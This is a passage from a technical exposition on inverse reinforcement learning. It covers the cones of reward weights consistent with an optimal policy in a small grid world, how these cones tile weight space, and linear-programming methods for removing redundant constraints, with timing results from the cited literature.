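| 4, 3, 0 (policy) | −2.71 | −2.71 |
| 4, 1, 0 | −5.41 | −3.61 |
| 1, 0 (policy) | −4.9 | −2.9 |
| 1, 1, 0 | −8.41 | −4.61 |

Under (−1, −4), the policy's route has the higher return in all three comparisons. Each of the twelve delays gives a lower return, since white cells have a negative weight. All fifteen inequalities therefore hold, and because checking single deviations is enough to establish optimality, no policy does better from any cell.

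Under (−1, −2), fourteen of the inequalities still hold. The only failure is at cell 2, where the short route is worth −3.61 and the detour −4.0951. The constraint vector gives the same gap directly:

(2.2851, −0.9)·(−1, −2) = −2.2851 + 1.8 = −0.4851.

Violating even one constraint puts these weights outside the class. They belong to the class of a neighboring policy, which goes left from cell 2 and otherwise makes the same moves.

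### How the terminal cell counts

Anyone who tries to reproduce these numbers has to decide what happens in cell 0. Brown and Niekum's comparison of the two routes includes the white reward of cell 0 exactly once, at the end of each route. In the matrix calculation, this corresponds to a row of zeros for cell 0 in every transition matrix, so that no state follows it. (Another way is to add a seventh cell that has no features and that the agent never leaves, and to send the agent there from cell 0.)

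A program could instead represent the end by a loop from cell 0 back to itself, which is easy to do by accident. The agent would then collect the white reward forever. Since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the count for every white cell would be (10, 0), and the count for the grey cell would be (9, 1). All twelve vectors along (−1, 0) would become (0, 0), because staying in cell 0 would be worth as much as moving among the other white cells. The remaining three would equal (0.9, −0.9). The class would grow to the half-plane w₁ ≤ w₀, which includes rewards with w₀ above zero.

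If cell 0 paid nothing at all, like the cyclist's office, the class would again be a wedge, but with a slightly different edge. The comparison at cell 2 would be

w₀ + γw₀ + γ²w₀ + γ³w₀ ≥ w₀ + γw₁,

and the grey cell would have to be at least 1 + γ + γ² = 2.71 times as bad as a white one. The weights (−1, −2.6) would then fall outside the class, although they satisfy both of the published inequalities.

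## The shape of the set of consistent rewards

The grid's class is a wedge between two lines through the origin. Adding features adds dimensions, but every behavioral equivalence class is still a closed convex cone, and in some classes the weights can change freely in certain directions without leaving the class. The classes of different policies fit together without gaps, so one can work out which behavior lies on the other side of each boundary.

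### Sums, multiples and averages

Suppose w and w′ both satisfy a policy's inequalities. Then for every constraint vector a and every number c ≥ 0,

a·(w + w′) = a·w + a·w′ ≥ 0 and a·(cw) = c(a·w) ≥ 0.

Sums, positive multiples and weighted averages of consistent rewards are therefore also consistent. The set is closed, meaning that it contains its boundary, because every inequality allows equality. Equality is allowed because an unused action may be as good as the one the policy takes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) instead assumes that the policy gives some probability to every optimal action. Unused actions must then be strictly worse, so the set loses part of its boundary.

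Someone with two candidate rewards for the same policy can average them. In the grid, (−1, −4) and (−1, −10) average to (−1, −7), which also produces the detour. But the average depends on the scale of each candidate, which doesn't affect behavior. If the second candidate were (−100, −1000), the average would be (−50.5, −502), and the first candidate would have little effect on it. It makes sense to scale both to the same length first.

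Averaging two rewards that belong to different policies can give a behavior that is optimal under neither. In the grid, the best plan is to enter the grey cell and stay there under (−3, 1), and to walk around on white cells forever under (1, −9). Under their average, (−1, −4), the agent heads for the exit.

Lazzati and Metelli average over a whole class to choose a policy for a new environment, where rewards in the class may have different optimal policies. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average shortfall over a set of rewards is the optimal policy for the average reward. The class is unbounded, so they have to choose a bounded part of it. Keeping every reward between −1 and 1 favors some policies over others. In the grid, the class of the detour policy fills about 5 percent of the square in which both weights are between −1 and 1, while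 the class for staying on white cells forever fills 37.5 percent.

Lazzati and Metelli therefore bound the value function and the advantages instead. When every state-action pair has its own reward, this gives the classes of all deterministic policies the same volume. In each state that a deterministic expert visits, the average reward is then, after rescaling, 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action. An agent that plans with this reward tries to repeat the expert's actions wherever it can. That seems a reasonable default, though the reward contains no information about why the expert chose those actions.

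The equivalence class doesn't determine how strong a preference is. The rewards (−1, −4) and (−1, −400) produce the same policy, but an agent in cell 2 that cuts through the grey cell loses 1.31 under the first and more than 350 under the second.

The scale would be visible if the agent's choices were partly random in a known way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that value some randomness, with a known strength λ. Such an agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q includes the value of later randomness. If λ = 1 and two actions differ in value by 1, the agent takes the better one 73 percent of the time. If they differ by 2, the figure is 88 percent. For these agents, the consistent rewards are exactly

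r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

with one freely chosen number v(s) per state. This set has no edges and is not a cone. It is a flat space with as many dimensions as there are states, and the same flat directions can appear inside the cone of a perfectly optimal agent.

### Directions that change nothing

The lineality space of a class is the set of directions in which the weights can move either way without changing the value of any constraint. Let A be the matrix whose rows are the constraint vectors and whose k columns correspond to the features. The lineality space is the null space of A, the set of all d with Ad = 0, and its dimension is k − rank(A). A singular value decomposition of A gives both the rank and a basis for the null space.

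The hiker's constraint vectors were (0.9, −0.81, 0) and (0, 0.9, −0.9). The matrix with these rows has three columns and rank 2, so it has one free direction, (0.9, 1, 1). The class contains the weights (1, 1, 0) for lake, summit and waterfall, and also (−8, −9, −10), which we get by subtracting ten times the free direction. Under the second set of weights, the hiker dislikes all three sights but can't avoid visiting one of them, and the lake is still the best choice. So the hiker's behavior doesn't show whether any of the weights is positive.

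The lineality space is the same for every policy in an environment. If d is a free direction for some policy, then all of that policy's advantages are zero under the reward d. All actions in any given state are then equally good, so every policy is optimal. The lineality space is therefore the set of weights that make every policy optimal, and one rank computation is enough for all policies.

Free directions can arise because the features are linearly dependent. Suppose we add a third feature to the grid that equals 1 in every cell. The weights (−1, −4, 0) and (0, −3, −1) then describe the same reward, and (1, 1, −1) is a free direction. This ambiguity is harmless in any environment, since the reward doesn't change. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rules it out by requiring linearly independent features in its theorem on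 recovering weights. The paper also warns that the rank of a matrix is very sensitive to small perturbations. If the transition probabilities are estimates, a singular value that should be zero will usually become a small positive number, and a free direction can seem to disappear.

Another source is a constant reward added to every state in a task that never ends. An extra reward of c per step adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so comparisons between policies don't change. Hidajat (2026), in *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces*, uses the same fact for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The features can express a constant if some weight vector gives every state the same reward, as (1, 1) does for white and grey cells.

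In the grid, adding a constant to both weights can change the agent's behavior, because episodes end and the routes have different lengths. Subtracting 1 from both weights in (−1, −4) gives (−2, −5), which makes grey only 2.5 times as bad as white, so the agent in cell 2 takes the short route. Adding 2 to the original weights gives (1, −2), and the agent never finishes. Both of the grid's edges are needed to describe the wedge, and their vectors (−1, 0) and (2.539, −1) have rank 2, so the wedge's lineality space contains only the zero vector. In the variant where cell 0 loops back to itself, the task never ends, and the lineality space is the line spanned by (1, 1).

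Constants are a special case of potential-based shaping. Choose any number η(s) for each state, and add

η(s) − γ E[η(s′)]

to the reward for each state and action. Over a whole run, the discounted terms cancel in pairs and only η(s₀) remains, so every policy gains the same amount from a given starting state. The hiker's free direction is of this kind. It comes from setting η to 1 at the summit and the waterfall, 0.9 at the lake and the hut, 0.81 at the trailhead, and 0 at home. These numbers leave the rewards of the trailhead, the hut and home at zero, as they must, because these places have no features.

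*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) notes that shaping always provides n free directions when each pair of n states and m actions has its own reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, shaping may provide none. Let Φ be the matrix of features for all state-action pairs, and let U be a matrix whose columns span the shaping rewards. If rank([Φ U]) = rank(Φ) + rank(U), the features can't express any shaping reward except zero. If the features are also linearly independent, the set of consistent weights has no lineality.

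The grid passes because cell 0 is white like the others. If cell 0 had its own feature, a free direction would add 0.1 to the reward of every other cell and 1 to the reward of cell 0. The final reward of 1 would be worth as much as collecting 0.1 per step forever, so the agent would gain nothing by staying or leaving.

### From the linear program to normal cones

A Markov decision process can be solved as a linear program, and this gives a second way to see the cone. Let f(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, and let α(s) be the probability of starting in s. Assume that every state has a positive starting probability, so that a policy with the highest average return is also optimal from every state. The program is to maximize Σ r(s, a)f(s, a) subject to f ≥ 0 and, for every state s,

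Σ_a f(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) f(s′, a′).

These equations require the visits to a state to match the arrivals there. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to minimize Σ α(s)V(s) subject to

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] for every state and action.

A policy is optimal if and only if some V satisfies these inequalities, with equality for every action the policy uses. These conditions are another form of the earlier recipe for producing members of the class. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state them geometrically: without safety constraints, the set of consistent rewards is the space of shaping rewards plus one direction for each unused action, along which only that action's reward decreases.

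If every state-action pair in the grid had its own reward, this cone would have fifteen facets (flat sides), one for each alternative action in the five non-terminal cells. None would be redundant, because under the recipe each advantage can take any value up to zero. The class in terms of w₀ and w₁ is the slice of this larger cone that contains the rewards the two features can express, and it has only two edges.

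The possible values of f form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the polytope's corners are exactly the deterministic policies and that each is the only optimum for some reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the polytope has at most n(m − 1) dimensions in a problem with n states and m actions. This equals the number of reward dimensions left after removing the n shaping directions.

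Multiplying each f(s, a) by the features of the pair and adding up gives the policy's average feature counts, μ. The achievable counts form a polytope as well, a kind of shadow of the first one in k dimensions. Its corners also come from deterministic policies, but many deterministic policies may land on the same corner, on an edge or in the interior. The return of a policy is w·μ, so a policy with counts μ* is optimal if

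w·(μ* − μ) ≥ 0 for every achievable μ.

The set of all w that satisfy this is called the normal cone of the polytope at μ*, and it is the policy's behavioral equivalence class. Kim and colleagues describe their start-state set the same way. If we picture w as an arrow, the optimal corner is the point of the polytope that lies furthest in the arrow's direction. Turning the arrow a little usually leaves the same corner optimal. The sharper the corner, the wider the range of directions for which it is optimal.

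### How the cones tile weight space

Every weight vector has at least one optimal deterministic policy, so the cones cover the whole space. They overlap only at their boundaries, unless two policies have the same average feature counts and hence the same cone. To see why, suppose w lies in the interior of two cones, whose policies have average feature counts μ and μ′. Both policies are optimal under every weight vector v near w, so v·(μ − μ′) = 0 for all such v, which is possible only if μ = μ′. Geometers call such a collection of cones a normal fan.

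In the grid, six cones fill the plane. The table lists them in order around the origin, so cones in adjacent rows share a border, as do the first and last. The average counts assume that the agent starts equally often in each of cells 1 to 5.

| Behavior | Class | Deterministic policies | Average counts (white, grey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to cell 0 and never enters grey | w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀, w₀ ≤ 0 | 1 | (2.61, 0.20) |
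| The same, but cuts through grey from cell 2 | 2.539w₀ ≤ w₁ ≤ w₀ ≤ 0 | 1 | (2.15, 0.38) |
| Goes through grey to cell 0 from cells 2, 4 and 5 | w₀ ≤ w₁ ≤ 0.1w₀ | 2 | (1.81, 0.72) |
| Settles in grey, but exits to cell 0 from cell 3 | 0.1w₀ ≤ w₁ ≤ 0 | 2 | (1.16, 7.22) |
| Settles in grey from every cell | w₁ ≥ 0, w₁ ≥ w₀ | 2 | (1.16, 8.84) |
| Stays on white cells forever | w₀ ≥ 0, w₁ ≤ w₀ | 216 | (9.80, 0.20) |

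With four actions in each of five cells, the grid has 4⁵ = 1,024 deterministic policies. Only 224 of them have a full-dimensional class, and 216 of these share a single cone because they all stay on white cells forever and collect the same features. The other 800 are optimal only on boundary lines or at the zero vector. If every state-action pair had its own reward, each of the 1,024 policies would have its own full-dimensional class. Two color weights can explain very few of the possible behaviors in this grid, and a demonstrator whose behavior isn't in the table probably cares about something other than color.

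How far the weights move is a poor guide to whether behavior changes. Moving from (−1, −4) to (−1, −400) doesn't change behavior, while moving from (−1, −2.6) to (−1, −2.5) sends the agent in cell 2 through the grey cell. The loss from keeping the old behavior after crossing a boundary can be small. At (−1, −2.5), an agent that still took the detour from cell 2 would lose only 0.035. Hidajat calls the smallest possible loss from keeping previously optimal behavior the "face-crossing price", and shows that it equals the sum of the one-step losses along the old route. In a task with H steps, a wrong first action that leads to an equal loss at every step loses H times as much in total as an error that causes the same loss only at the last step.

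### Crossing a facet

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, use the tiling to list every policy that is the best one for some reward. They have in mind a designer who knows only that the reward lies in some bounded region and wants the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. To compute that policy, it helps to know all the policies that could turn out to be best. Their algorithm walks from cone to cone:

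1. Pick any reward in the region, find an optimal policy, and compute the inequalities of its class.
2. For each inequality, use a linear program to look for a reward that violates it by a small margin and satisfies all the others.
3. If there is one, find an optimal policy for it, and add that policy to the list if it is new.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new policy until there are none left.

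Starting from the detour policy in the grid, step 2 reverses 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁ and keeps the rest, including w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ w₀. The solutions are the weights with 2.539w₀ < w₁ ≤ w₀ ≤ 0, the second row of the table, where the optimal policy cuts through grey from cell 2. Reversing w₀ ≤ 0 instead leads to the last row, where the agent never leaves the white cells.

The grid also shows two practical problems. The first is duplicate inequalities. Twelve of the detour policy's fifteen inequalities are multiples of w₀ ≤ 0. If a program reverses one and keeps the other eleven, the linear program has no solution, and there appears to be no cone across the boundary. The program has to merge duplicates first. The second problem is that the linear program may return any solution, including one beyond the neighboring cone. For example, reversing w₁ ≤ 0.1w₀ from the third row of the table allows the weights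 (−1, 0.5), which belong to the fifth row. The algorithm would still find the fourth row later, from the fifth, but choosing a point just across the middle of the facet avoids skipping it.

The running time grows in proportion to the number of policies on the final list. For each policy, the algorithm solves at most one linear program per state-action pair, and the size of these programs doesn't depend on how many policies it has found. Regan and Boutilier's earlier algorithm, πWitness, adds a constraint to its linear programs for every policy found, so each step gets slower. In Oh and Kim's experiments on random problems, their method was orders of magnitude faster.

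The list can still contain up to |A|^|S| policies, and it grows quickly with the dimension of the reward. With 64 states and 5 actions, Oh and Kim found an average of about 1,250 policies when the reward had three dimensions and about 10,700 when it had four. For larger problems, they propose an approximate version that follows random straight lines through the space and collects the policies whose cones the lines pass through. In the four-dimensional case, this version came within 5 percent of the smallest worst-case loss in 26 seconds, while πWitness took 243 seconds. To reach that level, the approximate version collected about ten times as many policies as πWitness, because it cannot search for the most useful ones first.

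A later result further simplifies the step across a facet. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that for almost all transition probabilities and rewards, the policies at two neighboring corners differ in only one state. An algorithm can then find a policy's neighbors by changing one action at a time and evaluating the results, so it has to solve a full decision problem only once, at the start.

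"Almost all" excludes regular layouts like the grid, where many cells share a feature and many routes have equal length. Four of the six crossings in the table need a change in only one cell, but the agent has to change its action in two cells between the last row and the first, and in three cells between the fifth and sixth rows. A search that changed one action at a time and kept only policies with full-dimensional classes would stop at both boundaries.

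## Removing redundant constraints by linear programming

An inequality is redundant if deleting it leaves the cone unchanged. Most of a policy's inequalities are usually redundant. In the six-cell grid, two of the fifteen are enough to describe the whole class. Redundant inequalities slow down later computations and can make them go wrong. For example, a duplicate row can cause a computation to miss the cone on the other side of a boundary. Linear programming, which minimizes a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities, can find all the redundant inequalities.

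### The procedure

Start with the list of constraint vectors, one per row.

1. Delete every row whose entries are all zero. It stands for 0 ≥ 0, which always holds.
2. Divide each remaining row by its length. The half-space stays the same, and rows that point in the same direction become equal.
3. Keep one copy of each row.
4. Take each row a in turn. Minimize a·w subject to b·w ≥ 0 for every other row b still on the list, and a·w ≥ −1. If the minimum is 0, delete a at once. If it is −1, keep a.

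Step 4 searches for a weight vector that violates a and satisfies everything else. If there is none, the other rows already imply a.

Brown and Niekum describe the same procedure in their appendix, but without the bound a·w ≥ −1. The other rows define a cone, so if some w satisfies them and has a·w = −1, then 10w also satisfies them and has a·w = −10, and so on without limit. For every row that should stay, the solver would therefore report that the program is unbounded, with no minimum to return. The calling code can treat this report as a reason to keep the row, but carelessly written code may treat it as a failure or read a meaningless number from the field where the minimum should be.

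The same technique works for inequalities whose boundaries don't pass through the origin. To test whether s·x ≤ t is redundant, Fukuda (2004), in *Is there any efficient algorithm to remove redundant inequalities*, replaces it with s·x ≤ t + 1, which lets the solution violate the original inequality by at most 1.

### Why the test works

The proof rests on Farkas' lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities. For any vector a and any finite list of vectors b₁, …, b_n, exactly one of these is true:

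- a = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_n b_n for some numbers λ₁, …, λ_n ≥ 0.
- Some w has b_i·w ≥ 0 for every i, but a·w < 0.

The two statements can't both be true, because the equation would give a·w = λ₁(b₁·w) + … + λ_n(b_n·w) ≥ 0. It is harder to show that one of them always holds. The sums of b₁, …, b_n with nonnegative multipliers form a closed convex cone. If a lies outside this cone, a hyperplane through the origin separates a from it, and the hyperplane's normal is the w we want.

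Let the b_i be the other rows on the list. If a is a sum of the b_i with nonnegative multipliers, then a·w ≥ 0 for every w that the program allows. The minimum is therefore 0, attained at w = 0. If a is not such a sum, some allowed w has a·w < 0, and we can scale it until a·w = −1. The bound rules out anything lower, so the minimum is −1.

The multipliers λ serve as a certificate of redundancy. Most solvers return them along with the solution, under the name "dual values", and anyone can check them by multiplying and adding. In the six-cell grid, the certificates for the two redundant directions are

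(1, −1) = (2.539, −1) + 1.539 (−1, 0),

(0.1, −1) = (2.539, −1) + 2.439 (−1, 0).

A row that has to stay also has a certificate, namely a weight vector that violates only that row. To test (2.539, −1) against the other three directions, we solve

minimize 2.539w₀ − w₁

subject to −w₀ ≥ 0, w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0, 0.1w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 and 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ −1.

(The rows are not scaled to unit length here, which keeps the numbers readable and doesn't affect the result.) The minimum is −1, reached for example at w₀ = w₁ = −1/1.539, or about −0.65. These weights make grey and white cells equally bad. They satisfy the other three inequalities, but an agent in cell 2 would take the short route, so the row stays. The weights (1, 0) violate only the row (−1, 0), so that row stays too. They make white cells rewarding, and the agent never finishes.

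*Combinatorial Redundancy Detection* (Fukuda, Gärtner and Szedlák, 2015) proves that the signs of the coefficients are enough to recognize a certificate of redundancy. For every redundant inequality, we can rewrite the system so that the quantity the inequality requires to be nonnegative is a sum of other nonnegative quantities, with no negative coefficients.

### Deleting one row at a time

Suppose the grid's list still contains two copies of (−1, 0). Each copy is redundant because the other implies it. If a program tested every row against the full list and deleted the redundant rows only at the end, it would delete both copies. Only 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁ would remain, and the class would seem to include the weights (1, 0).

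Deleting each redundant row immediately prevents both copies of a duplicated constraint from being removed, because the linear program tests the second copy against a list that no longer contains the first. Each deletion leaves the cone unchanged, so the final list describes the original cone. One pass is enough. If a row stays, some w violates it and satisfies all the other rows still in the list. Later deletions only remove conditions on w, so the row can't become redundant.

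Even after we merge duplicates, it isn't always safe to test every constraint first and then delete all the redundant ones together. For example, the inequalities w₁ ≥ w₂ and w₂ ≥ w₁ force the weights to be equal, so if we also have w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ 0, we can delete either of those two but not both. If we delete each redundant constraint as we find it, the order of testing determines whether w₁ ≥ 0 or w₂ ≥ 0 stays.

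Avis and Jordan (2024), in *Parallel Redundancy Removal in lrslib with Application to Projections*, had to solve this problem to test rows on many processors at once. Their program first solves one linear program to look for a point that satisfies every inequality strictly, such as (−1, −4) in the grid. If such a point exists, the list contains no hidden equations, and the processors can test all the rows independently after duplicates are merged. Otherwise, the program finds the hidden equations and uses them to eliminate unknowns before it deletes doubtful rows.

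### Clarkson's method

The simple procedure solves one linear program per row, and the first contains nearly all the rows. In 1994, Kenneth Clarkson published a method that also solves at most one program per row, but none of its programs contains more rows than the final answer. The method needs a weight vector z that satisfies every row strictly. If the policy came from known weights and there are no ties or zero rows, those weights can serve as z.

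1. Keep a list S of rows known to be necessary. At first it is empty.
2. Pick a row a that is neither in S nor deleted. Minimize a·w subject only to the rows in S and a·w ≥ −1.
3. If the minimum is 0, delete a, because S already implies it.
4. If the minimum is −1, the solver has found a w outside the cone. Move in a straight line from z to w. The first boundary on the way belongs to a necessary row, so add that row to S.

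Steps 2 to 4 repeat until every row is in S or deleted. The row added to S may not be the row a being tested, in which case a is tested again. Each linear program leads to one row being added to S or deleted, so there are never more programs than rows. Finding the first boundary takes only arithmetic. For a row b with b·z > 0 and b·w < 0, the line from z to w reaches b's boundary after a fraction b·z / (b·z − b·w) of its length.

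In the grid, take z = (−1, −4) and test (1, −1) first, with S empty. Suppose the solver returns w = (0, 1). The segment from z to w crosses the boundary of (2.539, −1) at 59 percent of its length, the boundary of (1, −1) at 75 percent and the boundary of (0.1, −1) at 80 percent, so (2.539, −1) enters S. A second test of (1, −1) returns w = (0.65, 1.65). The segment from z to this point crosses the boundary of (−1, 0) first, so (−1, 0) also enters S. With both rows in S, the tests of (1, −1) and (0.1, −1) return 0. The method has solved four linear programs, each with at most two rows besides the bound.

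The solver could also have returned (1/3, 4/3) in the first test. The line from z to this point passes through the origin, where all four boundaries meet, so it reaches all four at once. Avis and Jordan point out that the method may then mark a redundant row as necessary unless it searches further. Fukuda and Szedlák (2016), in *Redundancies in Linear Systems with two Variables per Inequality*, avoid such ties by moving z by a small ε in the first coordinate, ε² in the second, and so on.

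### What each method costs

Let m be the number of rows, k the number of features and s the number of necessary rows. Write LP(r, k) for the time to solve a program with r constraints and k unknowns. The simple procedure takes about m·LP(m, k). Clarkson's method takes about m·LP(s, k), plus s·m·k arithmetic steps for the straight lines. *Accelerating ERM for data-driven algorithm design using output-sensitive techniques* (2022) makes the same comparison and concludes that Clarkson's method is faster when s is much smaller than m. The paper also uses an extended version of the method to keep track of the cells of a partition, a task similar to walking from one equivalence class to the next.

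Avis and Jordan timed an implementation of Clarkson's method in the package cddlib and their own implementation of the simple procedure in lrslib. Three of their test problems show the effect of redundancy.

| Rows at the start | Rows at the end | Clarkson's method | Simple procedure, one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,447 | 3,444 | 165 s | 203 s |
| 40,000 | 3,551 | 729 s | 8,515 s |
| 40,000 | 261 | 83 s | 2,814 s |

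Clarkson's method was faster even with almost no redundancy, probably because its linear programs start small and grow, while those of the simple procedure start large and shrink. In the last problem, the simple procedure still took 145 seconds on 160 processor cores. But the two implementations come from different packages, and redundancy doesn't explain every result. In another experiment, on a system with 95 percent of its rows redundant, Clarkson's method took 455 seconds and Avis and Jordan's own single-processor implementation took 237.

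For an equivalence class with a few hundred rows, the choice between the simple procedure and Clarkson's method hardly matters, and the simple procedure is easier to write correctly. Clarkson's method suits problems with many thousands of states and few features, where most comparisons between actions repeat the same few trade-offs. With only two features, we don't need linear programming. If the class is a wedge like the grid's, we can sort the constraint vectors by angle and keep the two outermost.

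Fukuda and Szedlák give an alternative to Clarkson's method for systems in which each inequality involves at most two unknowns. They replace his minimization with a yes-or-no question, whether some point satisfies every row in S but violates a, and their method takes time proportional to mk²s log s. The number of steps depends only on the numbers of rows and unknowns, not on how many digits the entries have. No polynomial-time algorithm with this property is known for linear programs in general. The grid meets the two-unknown limit because it has only two weights, but with more features a single change of action usually affects more than two counts.

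The sign-based method of Fukuda and colleagues has no such restriction. If the constraints are in general position, with no unusual coincidences among their boundaries, it takes about as long as Clarkson's. Otherwise, the time bound contains the factor s^k, which is very large even with ten features. The method is mainly of theoretical interest, and Avis and Jordan knew of no implementation.

### Eliminating extra unknowns

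Redundancy grows quickly when a description of the class contains unknowns other than the weights. The start-state set for the hiker had an extra number v for the hut, with v ≥ 0.9 w_summit, v ≥ 0.9 w_waterfall and w_lake ≥ v. Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes v by combining each of its lower bounds with each of its upper bounds:

w_lake ≥ 0.9 w_summit and w_lake ≥ 0.9 w_waterfall.

Here there are only two combinations. With 100 lower bounds and 100 upper bounds there would be 10,000, and the next elimination could multiply them again. Programs therefore usually remove redundant inequalities after each round. In one of Avis and Jordan's tests, eliminating a single unknown from 261 inequalities produced 16,897 new ones, of which 1,686 remained after the removal. *Complexity Estimates for Fourier-Motzkin Elimination* (2018) avoids linear programming in this step by computing an auxiliary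 cone at the start and using it to recognize redundant inequalities. Its method also has a better bound on the number of arithmetic operations.

### What polyhedral software does

lrslib and cddlib can compute in exact arithmetic. cddlib and the Parma Polyhedra Library offer the double description method, which describes a cone by both a list of inequalities and a list of generators. For a cone without free directions, the generators are vectors along its edges. The grid's wedge has edges along (0, −1) and (−1, −2.539). The rows (1, −1) and (0.1, −1) have positive dot products with both edge vectors, so their boundaries touch the wedge only at the origin, and both rows are redundant.

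Amato, Scozzari and Zaffanella (2014), in *Efficient Constraint/Generator Removal from Double Description of Polyhedra*, explain how double description software adds one inequality at a time, updates the generators, and removes redundant inequalities and generators. They also give a faster way to update both lists after deleting a necessary inequality. An observer could use it to withdraw a constraint after learning that a demonstration was a mistake.

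Double description makes redundancy easy to see, but the number of generators can be very large. One of Avis and Jordan's systems has 3,551 inequalities and 303,965 corners. For highly redundant lists, Fukuda suggests a compromise of choosing a small set of necessary rows, only slightly more than the number of unknowns, and computing the corners and edges of the region they describe. Any other row that holds on all of these is redundant. In the grid, the rows (−1, 0) and (2.539, −1) would eliminate the other two directions in this way.

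### Rounding and noisy counts

Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds, so the minimum in step 4 will only be close to 0 or −1. A program should compare it with a value in between, such as −0.5. Duplicates are harder to detect, because two equal directions may differ in the last digits. Brown and colleagues treat two rows as duplicates if their cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, is below 0.0001, and keep either one. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 0.8 degrees. In the grid, it would merge (2.539, −1) with any row (c, −1) where c is between about 2.44 and 2.65.

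Suppose another route in a larger grid required grey to be at least 2.6 times as bad as white. After merging, the list might contain only the factor 2.539, and the weights (−1, −2.57) would wrongly pass. Merging deletes rows, so it can only enlarge the class. When both rows have unit length, weights that satisfy the remaining row can violate the deleted one by at most 0.014 times the weights' length. The loss in return is this violation times the deleted row's original length, which step 2 divided out. If that length was 50, the loss could be as large as 0.7 for weights of length 1.

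Nearly parallel rows can also make the linear program's answer unreliable. For example, (2.54, −1) is necessary when tested against (2.539, −1) and (−1, 0), but the nearest weights that violate it by 1 are (−1000, −2539). If the first entries of the two nearly parallel rows differed by only a billionth, those weights would be around a billion, and a solver that tolerates small violations could report the row as either necessary or redundant. One remedy is to replace the bound a·w ≥ −1 with limits of −1 and 1 on every weight. The minimum for (2.54, −1) is then about −0.0004, which shows how little the row cuts off and lets us decide whether the difference matters.

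If the discount factor and all transition probabilities are known fractions, exact arithmetic avoids these problems. The counts are then fractions too, so we can scale (2.539, −1) to (2539, −1000). Avis and Jordan divide each row by the greatest common divisor of its entries, which makes duplicates exactly equal, whereas dividing by the length usually introduces square roots. Exact arithmetic does not correct errors in estimated counts.

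The most damaging error of this kind comes from rows that should be zero. If two actions in some cell have the same effect but we estimate their feature counts in separate simulations, the difference might be (0.001, 0.002) instead of (0, 0). Every reward in the grid's wedge other than zero violates the resulting inequality, so this one row eliminates the whole class. After scaling to unit length, the row looks like any other, so a program must decide before scaling which rows count as zero, using a threshold based on the error of the simulated counts.

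Noise can also turn the twelve copies of (−1, 0) into twelve rows of the form (−1, e), each with a different small e. Inside the wedge, w₂ is negative, so the row with the largest e is the strictest. The redundancy test keeps that row and deletes the other eleven, so it selects the error that shrinks the class most. If that e is 0.02, the class wrongly excludes the weights (−0.05, −4). A wider merging tolerance limits this effect but also merges more rows that are truly different.

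### Checking the result

Weights that satisfy every original constraint also satisfy the reduced list, because the reduced list is a subset of the original. The deletion is therefore wrong only if some weights satisfy the reduced list but violate a deleted constraint. We can look for such weights by random sampling.

Random sampling easily misses small mistakes. Suppose a list contained both (2.539, −1) and (2.5, −1), and the program deleted the wrong one. The original and shortened lists would give different results on less than 0.08 percent of the square in which both weights lie between −1 and 1. A test of a thousand random points would miss the difference almost half the time.

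Points close to the boundaries are more informative. For each remaining row, we can test two points just on either side of its part of the cone's boundary. In the grid, (−1, −2.54) and (−1, −2.53) lie on opposite sides of the slanted edge. Solving the decision problem should give the detour from cell 2 for the first point and the short route for the second. This also checks the feature counts, which comparing the two lists cannot do. For small problems, Avis and Jordan recommend converting the inequalities into generators and back as another independent check.

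### How much reduction helps

Brown and Niekum ran their teaching algorithm on 20 random 81-cell grids, both with and without the redundant rows. The algorithm selects demonstrations, here single actions in single states, until they cover every row on the list. With the redundant rows, it chose an average of 66.7 demonstrations and took 12.4 seconds. Without them, it chose 17.2 and took just under one second, so removing the rows saved more time than the linear programs took.

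The learner did about equally well in both cases, choosing wrong actions in 0.62 and 0.67 percent of states. Brown and Niekum attribute the small difference to randomness in the learning algorithm. The number of demonstrations alone doesn't explain the shorter set's success, because the learner chose wrong actions in about 10 percent of states when it saw a similar number of randomly chosen demonstrations.

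Brown and colleagues applied the reduction to preferences in a driving simulator. A simulated human compared pairs of trajectories, and each answer gave one linear inequality on the reward weights. From 100 answers, the program produced a six-question test that correctly classified every reward function in the evaluation. This was one of their best tests. Linear programming was only partly responsible for its small size, because the program had also merged duplicate questions and discarded those whose trajectories were too close in estimated value. Brown and colleagues don't report how many questions each step removed.

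They also used the reduced list to test agents that can show only their actions, by asking what the agent would do in each state that produced a remaining row. In their grid experiments, this test took fewer questions than one based on teaching demonstrations, but more agents with the wrong reward passed.

The six-cell grid shows one way this can happen. The twelve copies of (−1, 0) are the same inequality, but they come from five different cells. If the program keeps a copy from cell 2, both remaining rows come from that cell, and the test has only one question. The correct answer is "down", but an agent that gets positive reward from white cells and never finishes could give the same answer. A question about cell 3 would reveal the difference, because this agent would not go up to the exit. A program that merges rows for such a test should record the states each copy came from.

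## Constraints from demonstrations that show part of a policy

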